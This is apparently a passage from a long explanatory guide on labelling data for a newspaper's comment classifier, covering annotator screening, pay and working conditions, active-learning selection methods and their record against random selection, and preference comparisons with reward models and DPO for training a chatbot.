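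- whether they flagged the same text as sensitive as OpenAI's researchers did
- whether they ranked model outputs in the same order as the researchers
- how well they answered sensitive prompts, on a scale from 1 to 7
- which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about

OpenAI used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the first two checks and a score of 6 on the third, but the final choice was subjective. The fourth check was a substitute for selecting by demographic group, which OpenAI said it couldn't legally do. After hiring, staff trained the labellers and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

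The selected labellers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same vendors without a screening test, to see whether the model pleased people who hadn't trained it. That group agreed 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. There is therefore no sign that screening raised agreement, but it may not have lowered it either, because OpenAI didn't assign people to the groups at random and had picked the first group partly for noticing sensitive content, which may mean noticing things that others miss.

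In earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so a 75% cutoff was demanding for this kind of task. In the same year, Anthropic instead hired mainly US workers with Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification and kept the most prolific, without filtering on agreement or any other direct measure of label quality, according to *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025).

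Outsiders know much less about current practice. Chalkidis audited the public documents for six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, and found nothing further from OpenAI on hiring or screening after InstructGPT. Anthropic's September 2026 system card has one paragraph on crowdworkers, which covers fair pay and wellness standards but omits the number of workers, screening method and agreement rate.

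*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index covers far more than labour, and its indicators and list of companies changed between the two years, so the drop is only a rough guide to how disclosure about labour changed. Still, most companies scored in both years had lower scores in 2025. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that regulation should explicitly require detailed disclosure of the labour behind training data.

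### A test that allows no mistakes

Luo and colleagues screened workers much more strictly than OpenAI did. Their Mechanical Turk workers first labelled 50 videos that the researchers had already labelled. To stay, workers had to agree with the researchers on more than 98% of the categories and more than 90% of the timings and written descriptions. With one risk label per video, a single mistake would give exactly 98%, so a worker had to get all 50 right. The final pool had seven people.

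Someone who is right 98% of the time has a 36% chance ($0.98^{50}$) of completing such a test without a mistake. At 95% accuracy, the chance is 8%. After discussing their disagreements, the researchers themselves reached 96% consensus on the set of videos from which the test came. Consensus among three people isn't quite the same measure as agreement with a final label, but a worker who matched the final label 96% of the time would have a 13% chance of passing.

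So the filter removes careless workers, but also many good ones who were slightly unlucky and people who see borderline cases differently. Luo and colleagues describe a video of a car slowly drifting towards another lane. They at first disagreed about whether the early drift was already a sign of risk, then settled it with a rule, which a prescriptive project can fairly expect workers to follow. But whether a tense protest looks dangerous is partly a matter of judgement. If the only workers left are those who always side with the experts, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer was obvious. This selection makes the 100% agreement on risk labels that Luo and colleagues later found between workers and experts much less impressive.

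A strict test also depends heavily on its gold answers being correct. If a test that allowed no mistakes had included the sentence about the Egyptian president, everyone who got it right would have failed, because the experts' answer was wrong.

Very strict screening leaves few annotators. For *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?* (2024), researchers required 99% approval, 10,000 completed tasks and two rounds of tests, and ended up with four annotators. In *Needle in a Haystack* (2022), only 12 of 200 workers passed a two-step screening process for judging summaries. On a long task, those 12 agreed with each other more than expert annotators did, but the paper treats agreement and correctness as separate goals. With so few people, each annotator's habits strongly affect the dataset, and the project slows down whenever someone leaves.

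Training may achieve much of what strict selection does. Luo and colleagues gave two undergraduates three hours of instruction, and both matched the experts' risk labels on all 20 videos in a separate check. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since an annotator with 95% accuracy would label all 20 correctly more than a third of the time.

A test of 20 to 50 items, with a pass mark of about 80% and feedback on mistakes, seems better for the newspaper's prescriptive labels than requiring a perfect score. In its survey of readers, the newspaper shouldn't filter people by their opinions. It can only check that they understood the question and paid attention.

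### What pay does to the labels

Paying by the task rewards speed. At ten cents a comment, an annotator who takes 40 seconds earns $9 an hour, and one who takes 20 seconds earns $18. The measured effects of pay on quality are mixed.

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) provides some of the clearest evidence that higher pay can lead to better work. The researchers asked 800 workers to spot the differences between images and randomly assigned 200 to each of four payment schemes. Workers who were paid more did better, and a proofreading experiment in the same paper gave a similar result. An unexpected bonus didn't make people work harder out of gratitude, so the researchers suggest that workers took more care because they thought it would make the buyer more likely to accept their work and pay them. In both tasks, people who keep looking will find more, but extra effort may help less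 with judgments such as whether a joke is demeaning.

*DialCrowd 2.0* summarises studies that conflict on how pay affects quality. In some, higher pay significantly improved quality; in others, quality rose up to a point and then fell; and in the rest, it stayed the same.

Telling people what their work is for has a small effect at best. In *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), a field experiment in which workers marked cells in images, telling workers the purpose of the task raised accuracy by 3.9% among Americans, a marginally significant result, and had no effect among Indians. Experience may also help. *Much Ado About Time* (2016), a study of video annotation, reports that workers improved as they became familiar with the tasks, though the study was not designed to test this.

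### What workers report

Surveys and interviews cover conditions that these experiments leave out. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and interviewed 15. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for this time. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight hours without pay averages about $11.76 an hour over all 37 hours.

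In the survey, more than half of the workers whose tasks came with an estimated completion time felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. And 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they didn't have adequate training. The report also covers unpaid training, unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work. Its sample may not represent data workers as a whole, and the survey didn't measure how accurate the workers' labels were.

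Each of these conditions could plausibly lower label quality, but the effect needs measuring. Annotators who aren't paid to read a guideline have a reason to skim it. Those who don't know how the buyer will grade them may give the answer they expect others to give, which would hide real disagreement. Insecure work may encourage people to rush or to work while exhausted. Mercor paused Katya's project two days after she started and then cancelled it, and when the next offer came on a Sunday evening, she worked until she had to sleep.

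Better pay won't necessarily remove the pressure to rush. In the survey for *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), the lowest pay Mechanical Turk workers said they would accept averaged $13.72 an hour. Of these workers, 73% said bonuses would make them try harder, and 49% said higher regular pay would. But one worker warned that very high rates make people hurry to complete as many tasks as possible before others take them.

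Conditions are often much worse outside the US. The AFP report quotes a Venezuelan in Colombia who earns 5 to 25 US cents a task across five platforms, and a Kenyan who had no mental health support while outlining wounds in photographs of dead bodies. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Kenyan labellers often earn a few dollars a day, and that their association is campaigning for better pay and mental health care and against strict non-disclosure agreements.

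Scale AI told AFP that it makes its pay bands clear and pays at least the local minimum wage. It also said it warns workers about sensitive content, lets them stop a task at any time, and offers mental health resources and an anonymous hotline. It declined to comment on lawsuits in which workers accuse it of failing to pay them and of exposing them to traumatic material without enough protection. Anthropic says it works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and follow its wellness standards. OpenAI's survey of its InstructGPT labellers found that they mostly enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair, but only 19 people replied.

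The newspaper could test these choices itself by randomly giving half its annotators a time limit, or paying half by the hour instead of by the comment, and comparing the two groups on gold items. But reliably detecting a rise in accuracy from 85% to 88% would take about 2,000 gold answers in each group, and more if some workers make most of the mistakes.

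## Choosing which items to have labelled

Once the newspaper has people it trusts to apply its guideline, it has to decide which of its million comments to send them. The loop in the first section picks the comments with a probability closest to one half, but this wastes labels on jokes that divide readers and can fill a batch with near-copies of one comment. Other acquisition functions try to fix one or both problems, but none beats random selection every time.

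### Scores from one model

Suppose the classifier now chooses between three categories: fine, rude but allowed, and delete. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, give three standard measures of a classifier's uncertainty about an item. The highest probability the classifier gives to any category is $p_{(1)}$, and the second highest is $p_{(2)}$.

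| Measure | Formula | Comment A: 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | Comment B: 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence (label the highest) | $1-p_{(1)}$ | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Margin (label the lowest) | $p_{(1)}-p_{(2)}$ | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Entropy (label the highest) | $-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$ | 1.07 bits | 1.57 bits |

Margin picks comment A, where two categories are almost tied. The other two measures pick comment B, where the classifier can't rule out any category. With only two categories, all three measures rank the pool in the same order, so the newspaper's choice of measure matters only if it has three or more categories.

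### Noise in the item, ignorance in the model

None of these measures can tell the vegan joke from a comment that is merely unfamiliar to the classifier. Comparing several models can help.

An older method, query by committee, trains a handful of models and picks the items on which their votes split most evenly. But counting votes ignores confidence, so two models that give a label probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 are as evenly split as two that give it 0.05 and 0.95.

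Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, proposed a score that takes confidence into account, called BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement). They start from a set of models that all fit the labels so far and look for the question whose answer should say most about which model is right. Computing this directly would mean updating the models for every possible answer to every comment, or two million updates for a million comments and two answers. They show that the same quantity, known as mutual information, equals

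$$I(y;\theta\mid x,D)=H\big[y\mid x,D\big]-\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta\mid D)}\Big[H\big[y\mid x,\theta\big]\Big],$$

where $x$ is the item, $y$ its unknown label, $D$ the labels so far and $\theta$ the parameters of one model. The first term is the entropy of the models' average prediction. The second is the average of their separate entropies. Neither requires any retraining.

Take two equally plausible models and two comments:

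| | Item 1 | Item 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "hostile", first model | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Probability of "hostile", second model | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Entropy of the average prediction | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average of the two entropies | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |

Entropy ranks the two comments equally, but the newspaper would learn nothing about which model is right from any label for item 1. If the annotator labels item 2 hostile, the chance that the second model is right rises from 50% to 95%. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which used the method to choose galaxy images for labelling, describes the target as "confident disagreement" between models.

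So item 1 looks like the vegan joke, and item 2 looks like unfamiliar slang. The inference about item 1 is less certain, because two models that have learned nothing also give 0.5 each, and two models with the same blind spot will agree on a wrong answer. A score of zero means only that these particular models agree. Many teams run one neural network repeatedly with random parts switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout, instead of training separate models. The resulting "models" may be too alike to reveal gaps in what the network has learned.

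### Filling a batch

Retraining a large model after every label takes too long and would keep annotators waiting, so the newspaper picks 200 comments at a time. The simplest way is to take the 200 comments with the highest scores. If a hundred readers have pasted the same slang insult, the batch may include all hundred copies.

*BatchBALD* (2019) deals with this by scoring the batch as a whole. If the batch contains item 2 twice, adding the individual scores gives 1.43 bits, which is impossible because choosing between two equally likely models takes only one bit. The mutual information between the model and the pair of answers is 0.88 bits, so the second copy adds only 0.17.

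Core-Set ignores uncertainty and tries to cover the pool. It represents each comment as a point, using the output of the network's second-to-last layer, and looks for a batch $S$ that minimises

$$\max_{x\in U}\ \min_{s\in S\cup L} d(x,s),$$

where $U$ is the pool, $L$ the items with labels and $d$ the distance between points. In other words, no comment should be far from one that has a label. An exact solution is impractical, so software adds the comment furthest from everything chosen so far and repeats.

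BADGE, the method that Ash and colleagues introduced, mixes the two aims. Its first step is to estimate how much a label would change the model:

1. For each comment, take the category with the highest probability, $\hat{y}$, and pretend that it is the true label.
2. Calculate how training on that label would change the network's last layer. The result is a vector $g_x$ with one block per category:

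$$(g_x)_i=\big(p_i-\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}=i]\big)\,z(x),$$

where $z(x)$ is the output of the second-to-last layer and $\mathbb{1}[\hat{y}=i]$ is 1 for the predicted category and 0 for the others.

3. Build the batch one comment at a time. Draw each new comment at random, with a probability proportional to its squared distance from the nearest vector already in the batch.

With two categories, the vector of a comment at 0.5 is five times as long as that of a similar comment at 0.9. Long vectors tend to be far from the others, so step 3 favours uncertain comments, and it almost never picks near-copies of a comment already chosen. Treating the prediction as right is cautious, because Ash and colleagues prove that any other label would give a vector at least as long. But BADGE uses only one model, so it will still select the vegan joke.

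Ash and colleagues compared seven methods on seven datasets, with different networks and batches of 100 to 10,000 items. Choosing items to cover the pool sometimes worked best early, and choosing items the model was uncertain about worked best later. BADGE generally did about as well as whichever was better at the time. Core-Set often did worse than random selection on complex data when the network wasn't designed for images, probably because the distances it uses to choose items then meant little.

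### The cold start

All these scores except pure coverage depend on a classifier that has already learned something, and coverage needs a sensible measure of distance between items. The newspaper has neither at the start, and if it labelled only 50 random comments, there would be a 36% chance that none was hostile.

A language model already trained on large amounts of text can make the first selection. *Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling* (2020) used such a model's errors at filling in missing words, but later results were mixed. In *ActiveLLM*, Bayer, Lutz and Reuter (2026) asked GPT-4 to pick the 32 texts that would be most useful for training from a set of 200 unlabelled ones. They then trained BERT, a much smaller language model, on those 32 texts with their true labels.

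BERT did better with texts chosen by GPT-4 than with 32 random texts on all eight tasks in a standard language benchmark. The gain was 17 percentage points for classifying the sentiment of film reviews. Selecting texts by entropy, least confidence or BALD often failed to beat random selection with so few labels, and could take hours.

On the film reviews, GPT-4's picks lost their advantage over random ones after about 100 labels. Using its first 50 picks as a starting set helped entropy and least confidence but not BALD. The prompt also affected the results. On Twitter posts about cybersecurity, the classifier scored 0.68 with random texts (where 1 is perfect), 0.72 with texts GPT-4 picked when told to think step by step, and 0.63 with texts it picked when it had to explain each choice. GPT-4's training data may also have included some of the benchmark texts.

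Other evidence suggests that the starting set matters little. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) tried 20 random starting sets for each split of each dataset and found similar results. But every set contained an example of each category. The newspaper can't ensure that without labelling comments first, and when a category is rare, finding an example is most of the difficulty. With 500 random labels to start from, the newspaper probably has little to gain from having GPT-4 choose informative comments. It could gain more from having GPT-4 point out comments that might be hostile.

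### Rare categories and useless outliers

*Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for Google search ads that are offensive only next to a particular search, such as an ad for a "night out dress" next to a search for children's graduation dresses. The filter blocks about one offer in 10,000, so random labelling would find almost none of these ads. Kumar and colleagues also say that human raters struggle to stay focused and consistent when nearly everything they see is harmless.

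They started instead from ads that people had already labelled offensive. Software linked ads with similar images or landing pages, spread the "offensive" label along the links, and used the ads that scored above a threshold to find borderline cases. Raters then labelled several thousand of those. The finished system showed over 80% fewer offensive pairings than the old one, but it also had a new architecture and millions of machine-made labels, so this comparison doesn't measure how much the search for rare examples contributed.

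Searching near known examples also saves computing. MIT's *Growing or Compressing Datasets*, a set of lecture notes, describes a method that scores only the nearest neighbours of labelled items, which makes a pool of billions manageable. The drawback is that the method finds more of what the newspaper already knows about, so a new kind of insult that resembles none of the old ones will stay in the pool.

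Choosing the items least like those already labelled has the opposite problem. The newspaper's pool will include pasted computer code, adverts and fragments in languages its annotators can't read. Core-Set picks these early because nothing else is like them, but labelling them doesn't help the classifier with ordinary comments.

BALD can fail in a similar way. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that BALD favours items whose labels would be informative about the model's parameters, whether or not that information improves the predictions anyone needs. The paper instead proposes choosing items by how much their labels would reduce uncertainty about predictions on the inputs that matter, which here would be a random sample of ordinary comments. An easier precaution is to delete duplicates, code and foreign-language text before selection starts, then read the comments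 that annotators mark "cannot tell" and remove others of the same kind.

### What selection does to the dataset

After several active rounds, perhaps 40% of the newspaper's labelled comments are hostile, compared with 2% of the pool. The higher share of hostile comments helps the classifier learn, but it makes the labelled set unrepresentative of the comments section. A journalist who used it to estimate how much abuse readers post would overstate the amount by a factor of 20. A classifier trained on it may also flag too many comments until the newspaper adjusts its threshold.

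The same comments are a poor test of accuracy, as the first section noted, but weighting can correct for this if selection involves chance. Let $\pi_j$ be the probability that comment $j$ entered the sample $S$, $N$ the size of the pool, and $e_j$ equal 1 if the classifier gets the comment wrong and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\hat{E}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j\in S}\frac{e_j}{\pi_j}$$

is an unbiased estimate of the error rate across the pool, provided that the classifier didn't train on those comments. A comment with a one in 100 chance of selection stands for 100 comments. But taking the top 200 scores gives every other comment a probability of zero, and no weighting can make up for comments that had no chance of selection. A separate random test set is simpler.

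The selected items' labels may also suit only the model that selected them. Bayer and colleagues cite several studies in which labels for items chosen by one model gave disappointing results when used to train another. The exceptions mostly involve closely related models, such as a small model that chooses items for the larger model it was derived from. The newspaper will probably replace its classifier within a year or two, and labels for randomly chosen items will be as useful for the next one as for the current one.

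### The record against random selection

Doubts about active learning date back to at least 2013, when a study recounted by Gonsior and colleagues found that random selection beat most active methods in 89% of the experiments. In 2023, a team that repeated a large benchmark of 17 methods found that more than half had no significant advantage over random selection. Other surveys have found that uncertainty methods do best, but each recommends a different one.

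Gonsior and colleagues tried to explain the contradictions by running about 4.6 million combinations of method, dataset, model, batch size and starting point. They drew small random subsets of these experiments to see whether each gave the same ranking of methods as the full set. With fewer than 2,000 combinations, the rankings varied so much that two studies could easily reach opposite conclusions. With about 4,000 or more, the rankings mostly agreed. They estimate that seven of the 17 earlier studies they list used fewer than 4,000.

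Results also depend on the software. Two implementations of the same method, QUIRE, had results with a correlation of only 44.5%. Even for two implementations of random selection, which eventually labelled the same items but in different orders, the correlation was only 78.5%. A method that does slightly better than a single run of random selection may therefore have done so by chance.

Some selection methods have clearly beaten random selection in recent benchmarks. In *BioDCASE* (2026), a challenge on recognising animal sounds, Core-Set scored 0.460 over the first 500 labels, against 0.390 for random selection, averaged over five runs. But on some image datasets in *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026), the selection rule behind Core-Set was consistently among the weaker methods. BADGE and random selection performed almost equally well on one of the image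 tasks when there were many labels, but on a non-image dataset random selection trailed even with many labels.

Whether active learning beats random selection also depends on how good the random baseline is. *nnActive* (2025) tested active learning for outlining organs and tumours in 3D medical scans. Every active method beat plain random selection, but most couldn't reliably beat a random method that deliberately drew many of its samples from the structures of interest, which make up a small part of each scan. *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026) introduced a method that beats these improved baselines on average, but not on every dataset. On abdominal scans with few labels, it lost 60% of its comparisons with the best improved baseline and tied the rest. When the models trained for 500 passes instead of 200, it won 20%, tied 48% and lost 32%. How well a selection method compares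 with random selection can therefore depend on how long the models train.

The newspaper's equivalent of the improved baseline is to draw half the comments at random from those that readers have reported. An active method is worth setting up only if it beats this baseline. A TikTok study, covered later in the section on language-model labels, found no benefit from active selection.

### Google's 500 labels

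Krause and Chang (2025), of Google's ads-safety team, reported in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* that they cut the training data for detecting unsafe ads from 100,000 examples to under 500 while raising the model's agreement with experts by up to 65%.

Their method starts with a language model that labels a large set of ads as, say, clickbait or harmless. Software groups the ads within each label and finds where clickbait groups overlap harmless ones. It then sends experts pairs of very similar ads with different labels, giving priority to pairs that cover more of the data. The team retrains the model on the experts' answers and repeats the process. Like BADGE, the method selects for both uncertainty and coverage.

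The headline figure, however, rests on a comparison in which much more than the selection method changed:

| | Baseline | New process |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels | About 100,000 | About 250 to 450 |
| Who supplied them | Crowdworkers | Pairs of experts |
| Share of unsafe ads | About 5% | About 40% |
| Quality of labels (kappa) | 0.59 and 0.41, crowd against experts | 0.81 and 0.78, between experts |

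The two kappa values in each cell are for an easier task and a harder one. With the new process, a 3.25-billion-parameter model's agreement with experts rose from 0.36 to 0.56 on the easier task and from 0.23 to 0.38 on the harder one. A 1.8-billion-parameter model barely changed (0.24 to 0.25 on the easier task, and 0.13 both times on the harder one). The factor of 10,000 in the title refers to larger production models, for which Krause and Chang give no scores.

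These results are good evidence that a few hundred careful labels can be more useful than 100,000 poor ones, at least for the larger model. They don't show how much of the gain came from choosing the ads well, because experts didn't label a random set of the same size. Such a set would probably have worked badly, since fewer than 1% of ads in normal traffic are clickbait and 450 random ads would contain four or five at most. A better control would have been for experts to label 450 ads drawn at random, half of them from those the first model classified as clickbait. This would have kept the expert labels and most of the balance between clickbait and other ads, and removed only the selection method.

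The gap between the new model and the baseline could also be smaller on ordinary ads. Krause and Chang split the experts' labels at random into training and evaluation sets, so they tested the models on ads that the process had picked for being confusing. The new model had trained on ads of that kind, while the baseline mostly hadn't.

Krause and Chang also say that their experts' labels need a kappa above 0.8 to outperform crowd labels reliably. With so few examples, each wrong label does more damage. The section on budgets covers how to divide money between new comments and repeat answers from unreliable annotators.

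### What practitioners report

Published benchmarks nearly always simulate the annotator by revealing existing labels, so they leave out much of what happens in a real project. In *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2026) report a survey, run between December 2024 and January 2025, of 144 people who work with language data. Of the 120 who had used computational methods to cope with a lack of labels, 63 had tried active learning. In a 2009 survey, 20% of respondents had used it.

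That isn't a reliable measure of growth, because Romberg and colleagues emailed 601 authors of active-learning papers to recruit enough users, and they warn against treating either survey as representative. The respondents' answers about obstacles are more useful. Among people who hadn't tried active learning, 49% said they lacked the expertise, 37% expected it to take too much work to set up, and 32% lacked suitable tools or didn't know of any. Only 14% doubted that it worked at all, while 25% had never heard of it.

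Users of active learning most often reported trouble with items that were hard to label, as one would expect when software seeks out difficult cases. The next most common problems were coordinating several annotators and choosing a model and selection method. Waiting for the model to retrain was a complaint in 2009 but no longer seemed to bother people much, and more than half would accept a delay of a day.

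Respondents described 33 projects since 2020 that used human annotators. Most projects used plain uncertainty sampling with a small language model, although more elaborate methods have existed for decades. Respondents rated 91% of the projects successful but said that active learning had been effective in only 67%. They said they would use it again in 28 of the 33 cases. These ratings are impressions, and a team can't know how well labelling the same number of randomly chosen items would have worked without trying it. Respondents also complained that they couldn't estimate the savings before starting.

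### When to try it, with a random arm beside it

Active selection is most likely to help when the pool is large, the category is rare, labels are expensive, and the model that selects the items is the one that will be used. It helps little when most errors come from questions people disagree on, or when labelling more randomly chosen items no longer improves accuracy. It is the wrong choice for a dataset meant to measure how common something is.

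The newspaper meets most of these conditions, so a trial makes sense. Counting one label per comment, it could run like this:

1. Draw 1,000 test comments at random before any selection, and keep them out of training.
2. Label 500 other random comments and train one starting classifier.
3. From there, build three training sets, each with 500 more comments in rounds of 100. BADGE or another active method chooses the first set. The second is purely random. The third is also random, but half of it comes from comments that readers reported.
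4. Shuffle each round's comments together, so that the same annotators label all three sets without knowing which is which.
5. After each round, retrain every classifier from scratch several times with different random seeds. Use the same model and training settings throughout.
6. Plot accuracy against annotator time as well as against the number of labels, because the active set will probably contain slower comments.

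Repeating the comparison is essential. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), which sets out standards for such comparisons, cites differences of up to 13% between studies that tested random selection on the same data with the same settings. The newspaper can repeat the random arm by drawing different, smaller training sets from the labels it already has. It can't do this for the active arm, because a different start would lead the method to select different items, which would need new labels. Trying several active methods is expensive for the same reason, so the newspaper should choose one in advance.

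*Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* suggests two ways to summarise how active selection compares with random selection. One is the area under the active method's learning curve divided by the area under the random one, over a stated range of label counts. The other is the number of labels the active method needs, as a fraction of the number random selection needs for the same accuracy. If the active method takes 300 labels to match what random selection achieves with 500, the fraction is 0.6. This assumes that both methods would eventually reach the same accuracy.

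A test set of a thousand random comments will contain only about 20 hostile ones, too few to detect most of the differences in this section. If a classifier finds 16 of them, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. The newspaper can add reported comments to the test set and weight them by their chance of selection, as in the formula above, but it should still expect to detect only large differences.

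The trial uses 3,000 of the newspaper's 5,000 labels. Most of these aren't wasted, since the final classifier can train on all three sets, but a better method could save money only on the remaining 2,000. With a budget this small, the newspaper could reasonably skip the trial and use the third arm, random selection with extra reported comments. With 50,000 labels to buy, the trial would use only 6% of the budget. If the active method performs best, the newspaper should still use about one label in ten on randomly chosen comments, so that it has some chance of noticing kinds of hostility that its classifier misses.

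## Choosing which model answers people should compare

Suppose the newspaper also wants a chatbot that answers readers' questions about its articles. Annotators will compare pairs of answers, and the newspaper will train the chatbot on their choices. Software can write as many answers as the newspaper likes, so the newspaper has far more to choose from than it did with comments. Thirty answers to one question make 435 possible pairs, and the newspaper may want to pay for a judgement on only one of them. The best pair to pick depends partly on how the newspaper will use the judgement in training.

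### From comparisons to scores

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

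If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of three points makes it 95%.

A reward model estimates these scores. Developers usually take a trained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust it to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. For $n$ comparisons, each with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training minimises

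$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i})-r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a real example in which two models were asked who the president of South Africa was. One answered Jacob Zuma. The other answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that the position could have changed, and the annotator preferred this answer. The loss is 0.69 if the reward model scores the two answers equally, 0.31 if it scores the Ramaphosa answer one point higher, and 1.31 if it scores that answer one point lower.

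Only the differences between scores matter, because adding five points to every answer's score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The model also treats disagreement as noise around a single score. If half the readers want short answers and half want long ones, it gives both kinds the same score, just as it would if nobody cared about length.

### Training without a reward model

One way to use a reward model is reinforcement learning, with the chatbot as the agent and the model's score as the reward. A penalty stops the chatbot from drifting too far from its original version. If $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the chatbot gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original chatbot, the aim is to maximise

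$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two versions are and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does without the reward model. It relies on the fact that this problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

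Here $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it disappears when one score is subtracted from another. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry model gives a loss that contains only the chatbot's own probabilities:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

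In effect, the chatbot becomes its own reward model, scoring an answer by how much more likely training has made it. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The scores differ by only 0.14, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63, so training keeps raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's.

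Which pairs are useful depends on the training method. A reward model has to learn which answer people prefer, so a surprising label is valuable. DPO also trains the model on the answers themselves, making the preferred one more likely and the other less likely. If the answers are nearly identical, these two changes largely cancel out, whatever the label.

### How sure the scores are

To choose pairs actively, the newspaper needs to know how uncertain each score is. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) put 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model and trained them all on the comparisons collected so far. The average of the networks' 20 scores for an answer is its score $r$, and their standard deviation $s$ is the uncertainty.

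Training needs two extra terms. One ties each network to its own random starting point, so that the 20 don't all end up the same. The other keeps scores centred near zero. Without it, one network could add five points to every score and still fit the comparisons just as well, and its disagreement with the other networks would look like uncertainty.

Each score then has a plausible range from $\underline{r}=r-ks$ to $\overline{r}=r+ks$, where the developer chooses $k$. The highest and lowest plausible chances that A beats B are

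$$\overline{p}=\sigma(\overline{r}_A-\underline{r}_B),\qquad \underline{p}=\sigma(\underline{r}_A-\overline{r}_B).$$

These limits can be too wide because the formulas don't account for shared errors. If the networks that overrate A also overrate B, those errors cancel in the comparison. The limits can also be too narrow, because all 20 networks depend on the same language model and share its errors.

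### Four kinds of selection rule

| Rule | How it picks a pair | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Widest uncertainty | Takes the largest $\overline{p}-\underline{p}$ | Learning about answers with uncertain scores |
| Thompson sampling | Draws a random score from each answer's range, takes the highest, and repeats until it has two different answers | Comparing answers that could be the best |
| Optimal experimental design | Takes the pair whose label would most reduce uncertainty across the whole reward model | Covering all the ways in which answers differ |
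| Large predicted gap | Takes the largest $\overline{p}$, or draws random scores and takes the highest and lowest | Giving the chatbot a clear contrast to learn from |

Thompson sampling occasionally selects answers that look weaker. If A's score is drawn from the range 0.5 to 1.5 and B's from −1 to 1, B scores higher about one time in 16.

Optimal experimental design represents each pair by a vector $z$, the difference between the two answers' features in the language model. If $p$ is the predicted chance that the first answer wins, a label adds $p(1-p)\,zz^{\top}$ to a matrix $H$, which measures how much information the labels give about the reward model's parameters. A D-optimal design picks the pairs that maximise the determinant of $H$, which shrinks the region where the true parameters could lie. A G-optimal design instead minimises the variance of the least certain prediction.

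The widest-uncertainty and large-gap rules can choose entirely different pairs. Suppose the newspaper can pay for one comparison and has to choose between two pairs of answers, each from a different reader's question. The ranges here are one standard deviation either side of the score.

| | Pair one | Pair two |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 1 (sd 0.5) and 0 (sd 1) | 2.5 (sd 0.1) and −0.5 (sd 0.1) |
| Ranges | 0.5 to 1.5, and −1 to 1 | 2.4 to 2.6, and −0.6 to −0.4 |
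| Lowest chance that the higher-scoring answer wins | $\sigma(-0.5)=0.38$ | $\sigma(2.8)=0.94$ |
| Highest chance that it wins | $\sigma(2.5)=0.92$ | $\sigma(3.2)=0.96$ |
| Width | 0.55 | 0.02 |

The widest-uncertainty rule picks pair one by a long way. The large-gap rule picks pair two, because its best case is 0.96 against 0.92.

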